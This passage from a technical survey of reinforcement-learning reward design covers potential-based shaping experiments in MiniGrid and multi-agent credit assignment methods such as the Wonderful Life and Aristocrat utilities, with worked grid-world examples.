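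The approach also worked with neural networks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 point per step. The shift that cancelled this penalty produced the best policies, and the only other setting that solved the task reliably was no shift at all. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright, shifts in the wrong direction left performance close to zero.

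### Whether the guarantee makes shaping safe

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's progress scores as the potential. They claim that, under the theorem, a poor potential "can only slow learning, not corrupt the fixed point". They checked this on a three-state task with four potentials, one of which had values up to 20 times the task's reward. The best policy was the same each time, but they compared the four possible policies directly, so the check involved no learning.

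Their construction also breaks two of the theorem's conditions. First, the terminal state keeps its potential. In the three-state task, a constant potential of 1 therefore changes the best policy's value from 0.9 to 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where the last term comes from the terminal state. If the potential there were −3, the agent would do better to stay put forever, losing 0.1 per step, than to finish and collect its reward. Second, the potential measures progress towards the current subgoal, and the algorithm switches subgoals between one step's reward and the next. If the old subgoal scores 1 on completion and the new one starts at 0, the agent keeps the potential it gained as a bonus for completing the subgoal, which can change the best policy.

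The guarantee is useful in practice when its conditions hold. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted exploration bonuses into potential-based form, which stopped their agents from converging to a suboptimal policy in two grid-world tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that potential-based rewards made a simulated humanoid learn only slightly faster, but made the results depend less on how the designer scaled the rewards.

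Bonuses without the guarantee can reduce an agent's success rate or greatly improve it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write bonuses that were not potential-based. In a task with a gap in a strip of lava, the average success rate fell from 64.4% without bonuses to 38.2% with them. In a task with a key and a locked door, it rose from 2.3% without bonuses to 97.6% with bonuses that the model had revised in response to test runs.

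### The MiniGrid experiments

Slow learning can amount to failure when training time is limited. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) used 160 training runs to measure what can go wrong while the theorem holds. They trained agents with PPO on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent must cross a 9-by-9 grid to the opposite corner through the only opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and a strip of lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1 point, depending on speed, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps.

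The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps. For the same task and view, only the reward differed between conditions. The researchers registered their main comparisons in advance.

They used two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around the obstacles. Each was minus the remaining distance divided by the distance from the start to the goal, so it rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. A third bonus, the control, rewarded every rise in the straight-line potential but did not penalize falls. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which would be 1 for an agent that always succeeded from the start of training and 0 for one that never succeeded.

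| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Control bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential helped a lot. Agents without shaping failed mainly because they couldn't find the opening. With the larger view, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent crossed the line of lava. The shortest path leads through the opening, whereas the straight line often leads up to the lava. The advantage over no shaping was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007), but the researchers found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less.

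On SimpleCrossing, the agents without shaping already succeeded almost every time. With the smaller view, learning was significantly slower with the straight-line potential than without shaping (p = 0.002), although the potential met every condition of the theorem.

None of the 20 runs with the control bonus learned either task. The agents moved in loops and collected 11.0 to 11.5 points of bonus in an episode that ran out of time, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under the straight-line potential. A round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns about 0.118. Repeated forever at a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 2 points, roughly as much as going to the goal.

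### Early deaths in lava

Terminal states have zero potential and all other states in these tasks have negative potential, so a step into lava raises the potential to zero and earns a bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus is about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent early in training responds to the large immediate bonus.

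In the first 500,000 steps of training with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. In a simulation these deaths only waste training time, but a physical robot could break. The theorem shows only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so a designer who needs safe behaviour *during* training must ensure it another way.

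Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of the cells next to the lava. This did not improve learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. The lower potential discourages the agent from entering those cells, but it increases the bonus for stepping from them into the lava. It also penalises the opening, which lies between lava cells.

### The per-step term and the runs stuck in loops

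To see what a learner receives at each step, Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts:

F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress, and the second is a term the agent receives at every step, even if it stands still. With a negative potential and a discount factor of 0.99, the second part is a small bonus that grows with distance from the goal, up to 0.01 per step at the starting distance. With a positive potential, it is a penalty that can outweigh real progress. At a potential of 50, the agent has to raise the potential by more than about 0.5 in one step to avoid a negative shaping reward.

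The per-step term doesn't affect the discounted objective. An agent that circled through its starting state forever would collect a discounted total of −Φ(s_0), the same as if it had gone to the goal. Without discounting, the per-step bonuses add up to as much as 3.24 points over 324 steps spent at the starting distance, compared with about 0.1 in a successful 20-step episode. Here, PPO learns from sums over short stretches of an episode and from rewards rescaled during training, so the term may still affect what it learns.

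On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while the other seven reached success rates of at least 94%. The per-step term was a natural thing to suspect, because in the failed runs an episode that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 points in total, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 points of an episode that reached the goal.

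The researchers then added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the per-step bonus into a penalty. Running out of time now earned less reward than reaching the goal, but two of ten new runs still never learned the task, while all ten runs without shaping had learned it. The new runs' average area under the success curve was 0.61, about the same as before the shift. The shift also gave the step into the goal a large negative shaping reward.

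The per-step term alone therefore does not explain the loops. One possible cause is the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates state values. With shaping, the critic has to learn V − Φ, and Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map, which an agent with a small view cannot observe. Another possible cause is the rescaling of rewards during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither. They ran the shift experiment only after seeing the failures, and with too few runs to settle the cause.

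## Measuring one agent's contribution to a team's score

Potential-based shaping preserves the total a learner is already working towards, but in a team, the designer first has to choose a total for each agent. The two obvious choices are the team's whole score, which is hard to learn from, and the part the agent earned itself, which can make the agents compete with one another. Around 2000, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a third option, rewarding each agent for the difference its actions make to the team's score.

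### Team rewards and selfish rewards

If every agent receives G, no agent can gain by harming the team. But G also depends on the other agents' actions, which in a large team hide the effect of one agent's choice, just as the 19 coin flips hid the effect of the first step in the earlier example. Tumer and Agogino liken the team reward to paying employees in stock options, which works better in a small company than in a large one, where employees can hardly see their own effect on the share price.

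Rewarding each agent only for the tokens it collects removes most of this noise. Tumer and Agogino call this reward the selfish utility. Although the selfish utilities of all the agents add up to G, an agent can raise its own without helping the team. As in the six-square world, it can take a token that a teammate was about to collect, which lowers G if the agent passes up a different token to do it.

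*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) makes the same point with rush-hour traffic. Drivers who each try to get home as fast as possible produce a traffic jam, even if the designer defines the system's score as the sum of their utilities. An agent's step rewards must add up to its utility, but the utilities of different agents don't have to add up to G.

### Factoredness and learnability

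Let z stand for everything that all the agents do in an episode, z_i for agent i's part of it and z_−i for everyone else's part. Agent i's utility g_i is factored if, for any two outcomes z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

sgn[g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] = sgn[G(z) − G(z′)]

where sgn gives the sign of a number: +1, 0 or −1. In other words, a change by agent i alone raises its utility exactly when it raises the team's score. The change may still lower the utilities of other agents.

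Few practical rewards meet this condition everywhere, so Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, define a degree of factoredness:

F_i(z) = Σ u[(g_i(z) − g_i(z′)) (G(z) − G(z′))] / Σ 1

Both sums run over the outcomes z′ that differ from z only in agent i's part, and u[x] is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of agent i's alternatives that move g_i and G in the same direction. The count must exclude alternatives that change neither g_i nor G, because otherwise the share would be less than 1 even when g_i is G itself.

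Learnability compares the agent's influence on its own utility with everyone else's:

Λ_i(z, z′) = |g_i(z) − g_i(z_−i, z′_i)| / |g_i(z) − g_i(z′_−i, z_i)|

The numerator is the change in g_i when only agent i switches to its actions in z′. The denominator is the change when every other agent switches and agent i does not. Agogino and Tumer average this ratio over many alternatives z′. Wolpert and Tumer average the numerator and the denominator separately before dividing, so a single alternative with a denominator of zero doesn't make the result undefined. Both methods give a signal-to-noise ratio, which is infinite for a utility that depends only on the agent's own actions.

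In general, a utility cannot be both factored and infinitely learnable. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, two agents each choose a number, x and y, and G = xy. Raising x raises G when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative, but a utility that depended only on x would rank the values of x the same way whatever y was.

### Subtracting a term that the agent cannot change

A difference utility has the form

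g_i(z) = G(z) − D(z_−i)

where D can be any function of the other agents' actions. Every such utility is factored. To prove this, take two outcomes z and z′ that differ only in agent i's actions. Then z_−i and z′_−i are the same, so D has the same value in both, and

g_i(z) − g_i(z′) = [G(z) − D(z_−i)] − [G(z′) − D(z_−i)] = G(z) − G(z′)

The two changes are equal, so they have the same sign. A policy-gradient baseline works for a similar reason, since it can depend on the state but not on the action.

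Difference utilities are not the only factored ones. Wolpert and Tumer prove that a utility is factored exactly when it is a function of z_−i and G that increases with G. Any such function is clearly factored. Conversely, if g_i is factored and the other agents' actions are fixed, two actions that lead to the same G must give agent i the same utility, and an action that leads to a higher G must give it a higher utility, so g_i is an increasing function of G. For example, 2G is a factored utility for every agent, but it doubles the noise along with the signal.

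Subtraction can reduce the noise without changing the signal. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* reports that, for one such utility, its learnability ratio has the same numerator as for the full score but usually a much smaller denominator. A good D rises and falls with G as the other agents change their behaviour.

A team of learners can settle at a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent can raise its own utility by changing only its own actions. If all the utilities are factored, these are exactly the outcomes in which no single agent can raise G. They need not be the best outcomes, because an improvement may require two agents to change together. Suppose agent 1 can fetch a token worth 10 or one worth 8, and agent 2 can fetch the same 10 or a token worth 1. If agent 1 takes the 10 and agent 2 takes the 1, the team scores 11. The score drops to 9 if only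 agent 1 switches and to 10 if only agent 2 switches, but it rises to 18 if both do.

### The Wonderful Life Utility

The Wonderful Life Utility takes its name from the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. It is the team's score minus the score with agent i clamped:

WLU_i(z) = G(z) − G(z_−i, c_i)

Here c_i is a fixed vector that replaces the agent's actions. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so the utility is factored for any choice of c_i. The simplest choice is the null vector, which removes the agent. In the token grid world, the utility is then the total value of the tokens on squares that only agent i visited.

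With the null vector, the utility also equals the agent's own takings minus the amount by which its presence reduced the others' takings. If an agent takes a token worth 10 that a teammate would otherwise have collected, and the teammate collects nothing instead, the agent's utility is 10 − 10 = 0. Tumer and Agogino note the resemblance to economic methods that charge people for the costs they impose on others, such as Vickrey tolls.

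An agent's contribution can also be partial. In Agogino and Tumer's 2005 task, 30 rovers observe points of interest on a plane. Each point adds its value divided by the squared distance of the closest rover to the team's score, and observations by other rovers add nothing. If a point has a value of 100 and the two nearest rovers are at squared distances of 25 and 50, the team scores 4. Without the nearest rover it would score 2, so that rover's utility from the point is 4 − 2 = 2, and every other rover's is 0.

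Before training any rovers, Agogino and Tumer measured factoredness and learnability for this task by sampling states from random behaviour. On a fixed map, a reward for the rover's own observations agreed with G less often than chance in part of the state space. The team reward's learnability was generally low, but adequate near the points of interest.

To compute the subtracted score, a designer needs only the formula for G and a record of what all the agents did, without predicting how the others would have behaved without agent i. Wolpert and Tumer consider this a crucial strength, but the proof holds only if agent i's actions don't affect the subtracted score. Suppose agent 2 can see that agent 1 has emptied a square, and turns away from it. Agent 2's recorded path then depends on what agent 1 did, and so does the subtracted score. Wolpert and Tumer's general version therefore clamps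 everything that the agent's action affects, including other agents' later moves. In the token grid world, agents observe only their own coordinates. Apart from what they learn along the way, their paths within an episode don't respond to one another, so clamping one agent's own visits is enough.

The choice of clamping vector affects learnability. For an agent with three possible actions, the null vector, which removes the agent, is (0, 0, 0), and the "average action" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as if the agent had taken a third of each action. No agent can do this, but the designer only needs to compute G for it. Tumer and Agogino expect the average action to give higher learnability than the null vector because it is closer to what the agent normally does.

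### The Aristocrat Utility

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, derive a second utility by asking which subtracted term gives an agent the clearest signal. Under mild approximations, the answer is the expected score over the agent's own possible actions, with everyone else's actions held fixed:

AU_i(z) = G(z) − Σ p_i(a) G(z_−i, a)

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a, each with probability p_i(a). This quantity, the Aristocrat Utility, resembles the advantage because it measures how much better the chosen action did than the agent's average. It is factored as long as the probabilities p_i stay fixed while the agent compares its actions.

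The Aristocrat Utility is easiest to compute when each agent makes one choice between two actions. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, by Tumer and Wolpert, tests it on a task in which each of 100 agents decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set. The team tries to bring the set's average error as close to zero as possible. After 200 rounds, agents with the Aristocrat Utility did best, followed by a simple search that kept a new random set whenever it beat the best one so far. Both did better than agents that received the team's score. With 1,000 devices, the Aristocrat Utility's advantage over the search reached a factor of 20. The Wonderful Life Utility's results improved with more devices only at about the same rate as those of random choice.

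### Single-step rewards for both utilities

Both utilities score complete episodes, but each is a difference between two scores, and each of those scores can be computed for a prefix of the episode. The telescoping rewrite therefore applies to them separately. Let L_{−i,<t} be the visits that all agents except i made before step t. The Wonderful Life reward for step t is

WLR_{i,t} = [C(L_{<t+1}) − C(L_{<t})] − [C(L_{−i,<t+1}) − C(L_{−i,<t})]

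The first bracket is the team's gain at step t, GR_t. The second is what the others would have gained at that step if agent i had never been present. Over the episode, the first brackets add up to G and the second brackets add up to the score without agent i, so the undiscounted total is WLU_i.

For the Aristocrat Utility, a now stands for a whole sequence of moves and L^a for the visits it produces:

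AR_{i,t} = GR_t − Σ p_i(a) [C(L_{−i,<t+1} + L^a_{<t+1}) − C(L_{−i,<t} + L^a_{<t})]

These rewards add up to AU_i by the same cancellation. An agent has far too many possible sequences of moves to average over, so the experiments used an approximation.

Both formulas replace the agent's earlier moves as well as its current one. A designer might instead compare the team's gain at step t with the gain it would have made if agent i had skipped only that step. This comparison rewards the agent for emptying a square but never penalizes it when a teammate later reaches the empty square. Tumer and Agogino (2004) warn that rewards that make agents cooperate at one step may lead to poor cooperation at later steps.

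### Two agents and two tokens

The miniature world shows how these rewards work. Its squares are numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. Agent 1 starts on square 1 and agent 2 on square 4. The token worth 10 is on square 3 and the token worth 5 is on square 6. Agent 1 can collect a token only by moving right twice. Agent 2 can get the 10 by moving left first, or the 5 by moving right twice.

Tumer and colleagues compare two outcomes in which agent 1 moves right twice. If agent 2 goes left, it takes the token worth 10 on the first step. The team gains 10, and without agent 2 it would have gained nothing, so agent 2's Wonderful Life reward is +10. On the second step, agent 1 reaches the now-empty square and the team gains nothing. Without agent 2, agent 1 would have collected the token there and the team would have gained 10, so agent 2's reward is −10. Agent 2's total is 0 because the team would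 have collected that token anyway.

If agent 2 moves right twice instead, its rewards are 0 and then 15 − 10 = 5. With γ = 1, a Q-learner can find the better plan. Once it has learned that square 3 leads to −10, it estimates 10 − 10 = 0 for going left and 0 + 5 = 5 for going right. With γ below 1, the +10 and the −10 would no longer cancel.

The table lists every combination of moves that matters. Each pair of numbers gives the utilities of agent 1 and agent 2, computed with the null vector as the clamp.

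| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | G | Selfish | Wonderful Life | Equilibrium under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | Left first | 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 | Selfish |
| Right twice | Right twice | 15 | 10, 5 | 10, 5 | Team, Wonderful Life |
| Right twice | Right, then left | 10 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | None |
| Anything else | Left first | 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | All three |
| Anything else | Right twice | 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | None |
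| Anything else | Right, then left | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None |

Under selfish utilities, agent 2 always prefers the 10, so the team cannot settle on the outcome worth 15. Even if the agents found it by accident, agent 2 would switch to raise its own utility from 5 to 10, regardless of the 10 points agent 1 would lose. Tumer and Agogino point out that the selfish outcome in the first row is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. A Pareto-optimal outcome therefore does not necessarily maximise G.

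Under the Wonderful Life Utility, the first row is no longer an equilibrium and the second row is. The fourth row is also an equilibrium, although it scores only 10. Agent 1 collects nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to move right twice, and while it stays away, agent 2 does best by taking the token worth 10. This equilibrium is fragile because if agent 1 moves right twice while exploring, agent 2's utility for taking that token falls to 0 and the token worth 5 becomes the better choice.

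The Aristocrat Utility ranks agent 2's options the same way. If agent 1 moves right twice and agent 2 is equally likely to choose any of its four sequences, G averages (10 + 10 + 15 + 10)/4 = 11.25. Subtracting this average from G gives agent 2 −1.25 for going left first and 3.75 for moving right twice. The single-step rewards are +5 and −6.25 for going left first, and −5 and +8.75 for moving right twice.

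The example also shows that subtraction doesn't always reduce the noise. When the agents fetch separate tokens, G would fall by 10 if agent 1 stayed away, but agent 2's Wonderful Life Utility would remain 5. When both go for the larger token, G would remain 10 if agent 1 stayed away, but agent 2's utility would rise from 0 to 10. Wolpert and Tumer expect the largest gains in big systems, where most of the other agents affect G in ways that don't depend on agent i. Those effects appear in both scores and cancel.

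### The grid-world experiments of 2002

Earlier tests of difference utilities had involved single-step decisions. The token grid world was harder because agents had to learn sequences of moves. In the conference paper, Tumer and colleagues used the 100-agent set-up described earlier and a smaller one with 10 agents on a 10-by-10 grid for 10 steps. In their longer report, Tumer and Agogino replaced the smaller one with the 40-agent set-up. All runs lasted 1,000 training episodes, and the researchers measured the share of the total token value that the team collected.

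The longer report used three layouts of tokens:

- In the corner world, the most valuable tokens lie in one corner, with a second group near the agents' starting point in the middle and tokens of little value everywhere else.
- The incline world also has its best tokens in one corner, but token values change more smoothly, and a ridge of fairly valuable tokens runs along one side.
- The random world has a new layout in every trial, with one cluster of valuable tokens for every three agents.

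In the corner world with 40 agents, the selfish agents did worse than agents that moved at random, because they all headed for the same corner. Agents that received the team's reward did slightly better but learned slowly. Both groups got worse early in training, and only the team-reward agents recovered. The Wonderful Life Utility with the null vector and the approximate Aristocrat Utility both did very well, and the Wonderful Life Utility with the average action came close to the optimum. With 100 agents, the order was similar, but the team reward did worse and the average action now clearly outperformed the null vector.

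The selfish agents did better in the other two layouts. In the incline world, they picked up enough tokens of moderate value on the way to the corner to help the team even while competing. They did less well in the random world, which has large areas with little to collect. The team-reward agents collected more in the incline world than in the corner world, but they barely improved during training. The Wonderful Life Utility did well in all three layouts with either clamp.

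Tumer and Agogino also varied the team from 10 to 100 agents, enlarging the grid and lengthening the episodes in proportion to keep the task about equally hard. The team reward worked tolerably with few agents but deteriorated quickly as the team grew, while the difference utilities were hardly affected. The learnability argument predicts this pattern, which is stronger evidence for it than the ranking in any single set-up.

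### A replication and two harder grids

The poor result for selfish agents depended on the learning rate. 't Hoen and Bohte repeated the 10-agent experiment in 2003 and at first got the same result, with the selfish agents collecting about 40% of the token value. The original learners had used a step size α that starts near 1 and is still 0.2 after 20,000 visits to a square, so their estimates swung strongly with each new reward. With α fixed at 0.1, the selfish agents collected about 80% within 300 episodes. The Wonderful Life agents matched the published results in a typical good run, but did less well on average over 100 runs. 't Hoen and Bohte concluded that the original grid was a weaker test of coordination than its designers had claimed.

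They then built two grids where poor coordination lowers the score more. The first is a 10-by-10 grid with a token worth 1 on every square except the starting one, and eight agents that can also move diagonally. Selfish agents and team-reward agents both reached about 80% of the possible score. The Wonderful Life agents reached only 82% because they looped back over squares they had already emptied. Revisiting those squares earns an agent 0, which is better than the negative reward for interfering with a teammate. Adding a penalty for revisiting squares raised performance considerably.

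The second grid has tokens of different values around its edge, and the agents can collect them all only if each goes for a different one. Selfish agents briefly reached about 50% before competition for the best tokens made them indecisive. Team-reward agents had reached only about 70% after 50,000 episodes. Wonderful Life agents with the revisiting penalty learned to collect all the tokens.

This last result favors the difference reward most clearly, but the comparison is confounded because only the Wonderful Life agents had the extra penalty. The penalty also depends on the agent's own path, so the combined reward is no longer a difference utility and the proof of factoredness doesn't apply to it.

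On a variant of the second grid, 't Hoen and Bohte tried two ways of handling the delay between an agent taking a teammate's token and being penalised for it. One version of their learner penalised an agent immediately for taking a token that another agent would reach later. The other used Q(λ), which passes each reward back along the agent's recent path. Both sped up learning by nearly the same amount.

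### The same choice in teams of language models

Researchers who train teams of language models now have to choose between shared and individual rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites Kimi's Agent Swarm, whose runs involve up to 1,500 coordinated steps or tool calls. If every agent receives equal credit, a message that decided the outcome earns no more than a routine one.

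*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward for accuracy with a reward based on each agent's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the members could have joined the team. Shapley values add up to the team's score, but on their own they are not factored. In the two-token world, when agent 1 moves right twice, agent 2's Shapley value is 5 whether it takes the token worth 10, for which the agents split the credit, or fetches the other one. Agent 2 is therefore indifferent between team scores of 10 and 15, and it would prefer the worse outcome if the smaller token were worth 4. Adding a shared reward to the Shapley value breaks the tie in favour of the higher team score.

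*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) uses agents' individual rewards to optimise the team's objective. It argues that replacing them with a single team score loses information, because individual rewards cannot be recovered from their sum.

Separating agents' contributions helps a team more when those contributions interact strongly. *COSAC* (2026) tests counterfactual credit on multiple-choice questions that several language-model agents answer together. One team reward is the share of agents that choose the right answer. Another, the consensus reward, is zero unless the most common answer is right, and otherwise equals the share of agents that chose it. If two of three agents are right, both rewards are 2/3. If one of those two switches to the third agent's wrong answer, the first reward falls to 1/3 and the consensus reward to 0. COSAC's method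 did best under both rewards and under an equal mixture of them. Its lead was largest under the consensus reward, where the effect of one agent's answer depends most on the others' answers.

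## Approximating counterfactuals that cannot be computed

A difference utility requires the score the team would have had if one agent had acted differently. Many tasks have no formula for this score. The token grid world has one, but the exact Aristocrat Utility still requires far too much computation there. Practical methods therefore subtract an approximation, which may require extra computation, add noise or lose factoredness, the guarantee that an agent raises its own utility exactly when it raises the team's score.

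### Why the exact term is out of reach

The Aristocrat Utility subtracts the average score over everything the agent could have done. An agent that chooses among four moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and each needs its own score. Tumer and Agogino expected estimates from a random sample of these sequences to be very inaccurate.

The average also depends on the agent's own policy. When the agent learns from the utility, its action probabilities change, so the utility it learned from is no longer the Aristocrat Utility of its new policy. Tumer and Agogino call this the self-consistency problem. A designer can avoid it by fixing the probabilities in advance, but then the subtracted term is no longer the agent's true average.

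The Wonderful Life Utility avoids both problems by replacing the agent's actions with one fixed vector, but two others remain. Teammates might have behaved differently without the agent, in ways the designer can't predict. The score may also come from a simulator or the real world, in which case the designer sees the result of what happened but has no formula for calculating the counterfactual score.

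### Clamping to a null action

Deleting the agent's moves from the record is the approximation that takes the least computation. It needs one extra score per agent, but it assumes that the teammates would have made the same moves without the agent's moves.

Suppose agent 2 can take a token worth 10 or one worth 6. Its teammate takes the 10 if it is still there and otherwise takes a token worth 5. If agent 2 takes the 10, the team scores 15. Removing agent 2 from the record leaves 5, so its utility is 15 − 5 = 10. If it takes the 6, the team scores 16 and removing it leaves 10, so its utility is 6. Agent 2 therefore learns to take the 10, which is worse for the team. Running the episode again without agent 2 fixes this, because the teammate then collects 10 and agent 2's utilities become 15 − 10 = 5 for taking the 10 and 16 − 10 = 6 for taking the 6.

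Such reruns need a simulator and one extra run per agent. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, notes that Tumer and Agogino used them in 2007 to train agents that manage air traffic.

Removing an agent can also give no information when a task needs several agents at once. If a rock takes three rovers to lift and only one has arrived, removing that rover doesn't change the score, so it gets no credit for being in the right place. Moghaddasi describes D++, a method that instead adds imagined copies of the agent and measures how the score changes. With two added copies, the rover at the rock would complete the lift.

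### Averaging over the last step

For the grid world, Tumer and Agogino considered only the alternatives at each single step. From its real position, an agent could have entered four squares, and they treated these as equally likely. Let L^a record the squares the agent would have entered by choosing direction a at every step, starting each time from its real position. The approximate Aristocrat reward is

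AR_{i,t} ≈ GR_t − ¼ Σ [C(L_{−i,<t+1} + L^a_{<t+1}) − C(L_{−i,<t} + L^a_{<t})]

where the sum runs over the four directions. Clamping to the average action uses the same alternatives but averages the visits before scoring them. Let M = ¼ Σ L^a, so that each of the four squares receives a quarter of a visit. Then

WLR_{i,t} ≈ GR_t − [C(L_{−i,<t+1} + M_{<t+1}) − C(L_{−i,<t} + M_{<t})]

The approximate Aristocrat reward needs four counterfactual scores per agent at each step, and the clamped version needs one. Even if averaging over whole sequences were computationally feasible, it would be less useful for clamping, because it would spread the agent so thinly over the grid that the result would resemble removing the agent.

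The score for the average number of visits can differ from the average score. If an agent is equally likely to enter a square twice or never, it makes one visit on average. The formula C counts the whole token for one visit, but the expected value is only half the token. Tumer and Agogino expect the shortcut to work well when the score changes fairly smoothly.

In the experiments, the approximate Aristocrat Utility did no better than clamping to the null vector and much worse than clamping to the average action. In theory, the exact version is better because it subtracts the agent's true average, but the approximation replaces this with an average over four equally likely moves. A poor estimate of the agent's average does less harm to clamping, because any fixed vector gives a factored utility.

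Tumer and Agogino's explanation slightly overstates the case for clamping, because their average action isn't fixed. It starts from the agent's real position, which depends on its earlier moves. In the six-square world, where an agent has two possible moves, the averages use halves instead of quarters. When agent 1 moves right twice, both approximations give agent 2 a total of 0 for going left first, 2.5 for going right twice and −2.5 for going right and then left. The team scores 10 whether agent 2 goes left first or goes right and then left, but agent 2's utility differs, so neither approximation is exactly factored. Both still rank the best plan first.

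### Leaving out or estimating what an agent cannot see

An agent that computes its own utility may not know what everyone else did. Let z° be the part of the episode that agent i can observe. Agogino and Tumer describe two substitutes for the difference utility. The truncated difference utility leaves out everything unknown:

TDU_i(z) = G(z°) − G(z°_{−i})

The estimated difference utility takes an expected value over the unknown part:

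EDU_i(z) = E[G(z) − G(z_{−i}) | z°]

Truncation is easy to compute and gives a clear signal because it leaves out the noise from distant agents. But it also leaves out useful information from them, so it can reward the wrong actions. If agent 2 in the six-square world observes only its own path, its truncated utility is 10 for taking the larger token and 5 for the smaller one, whatever agent 1 does. This is the selfish utility that kept the team at 10 instead of 15.

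For the estimate, suppose agent 2 has learned that agent 1 moves right twice in 60% of episodes and stays away in the rest. Taking the larger token adds 10 to the team's score only when agent 1 stays away, so the estimated utility of taking it is 4. Taking the smaller token always adds 5. The team averages 10 if agent 2 takes the larger token and 11 if it takes the smaller, so the choice with the higher estimate is also better for the team on average. The estimate isn't factored, because in the 40% of episodes where agent 1 stays away, the larger token would give the team more.

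If the expectations are correct, an agent that raises its estimated utility also raises the team's expected score, given what the agent can observe. Truncation does not guarantee this.

### Monte Carlo and Q-learning as difference utilities

Agogino and Tumer use these utilities to connect credit among agents with credit over time. They assign each state a node that picks the agent's action there. Removing a node means replacing its action with a null action, which sends the agent to a state where it stays and receives zero reward at every step.

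Suppose an episode has rewards of 3, −1, 4 and 2, for a total of 8. If the node that chose the second action gives the null action instead, the agent receives only the first reward, so the total is 3. The node's difference utility is 8 − 3 = 5, which is −1 + 4 + 2, the sum of the rewards from its own action onwards. In general, if the agent first reaches a node at step t, the rewards before t cancel and the node's difference utility is

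r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

This is the undiscounted return that a Monte Carlo learner uses.

A node that has to learn before the episode ends doesn't know the later actions. If it truncates them, the score is 3 − 1 = 2 with the node and 3 without it, so its utility is −1. Truncation therefore leaves only the immediate reward, the same as setting γ to 0. If the node estimates the rest instead, its utility is the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. The table of the next node already contains estimates of that sum. As exploration fades, the agent will almost always choose the action with the highest estimate, so the utility becomes

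r_t + max Q(s_{t+1}, a′)

This is the Q-learning target with γ = 1. Agogino and Tumer get Q-learning rather than Sarsa because the next action isn't yet available to the node.

| What the node does about later actions | Utility | Equivalent learner |
|---|---|---|
| Waits until it knows them | Difference utility | Monte Carlo |
| Leaves them out | Truncated | Immediate reward only (γ = 0) |
| Estimates their rewards | Estimated | Q-learning |

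The equivalence makes the drawback of truncation easier to see. Few designers would train an agent on immediate rewards alone in a task that needs planning. But in a team, the same mistake can look attractive because the truncated utility is easy to learn from. Agogino and Tumer warn that the complexity of a team can make this danger harder to notice.

### Letting a critic supply the counterfactual

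Deep reinforcement learning often has no formula for the score and no simulator that can rerun an episode. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use a learned critic instead. Their method, COMA, trains one neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the team's expected return after the joint action a in state s. Agent i's credit for its action is

A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(b | h_i) Q(s, (a_{−i}, b))

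where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions b, and h_i is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The subtracted term is the team's expected return if agent i had drawn its action afresh from its policy and everyone else had acted as they did. The critic may see the whole state because only training uses it. Afterwards, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations.

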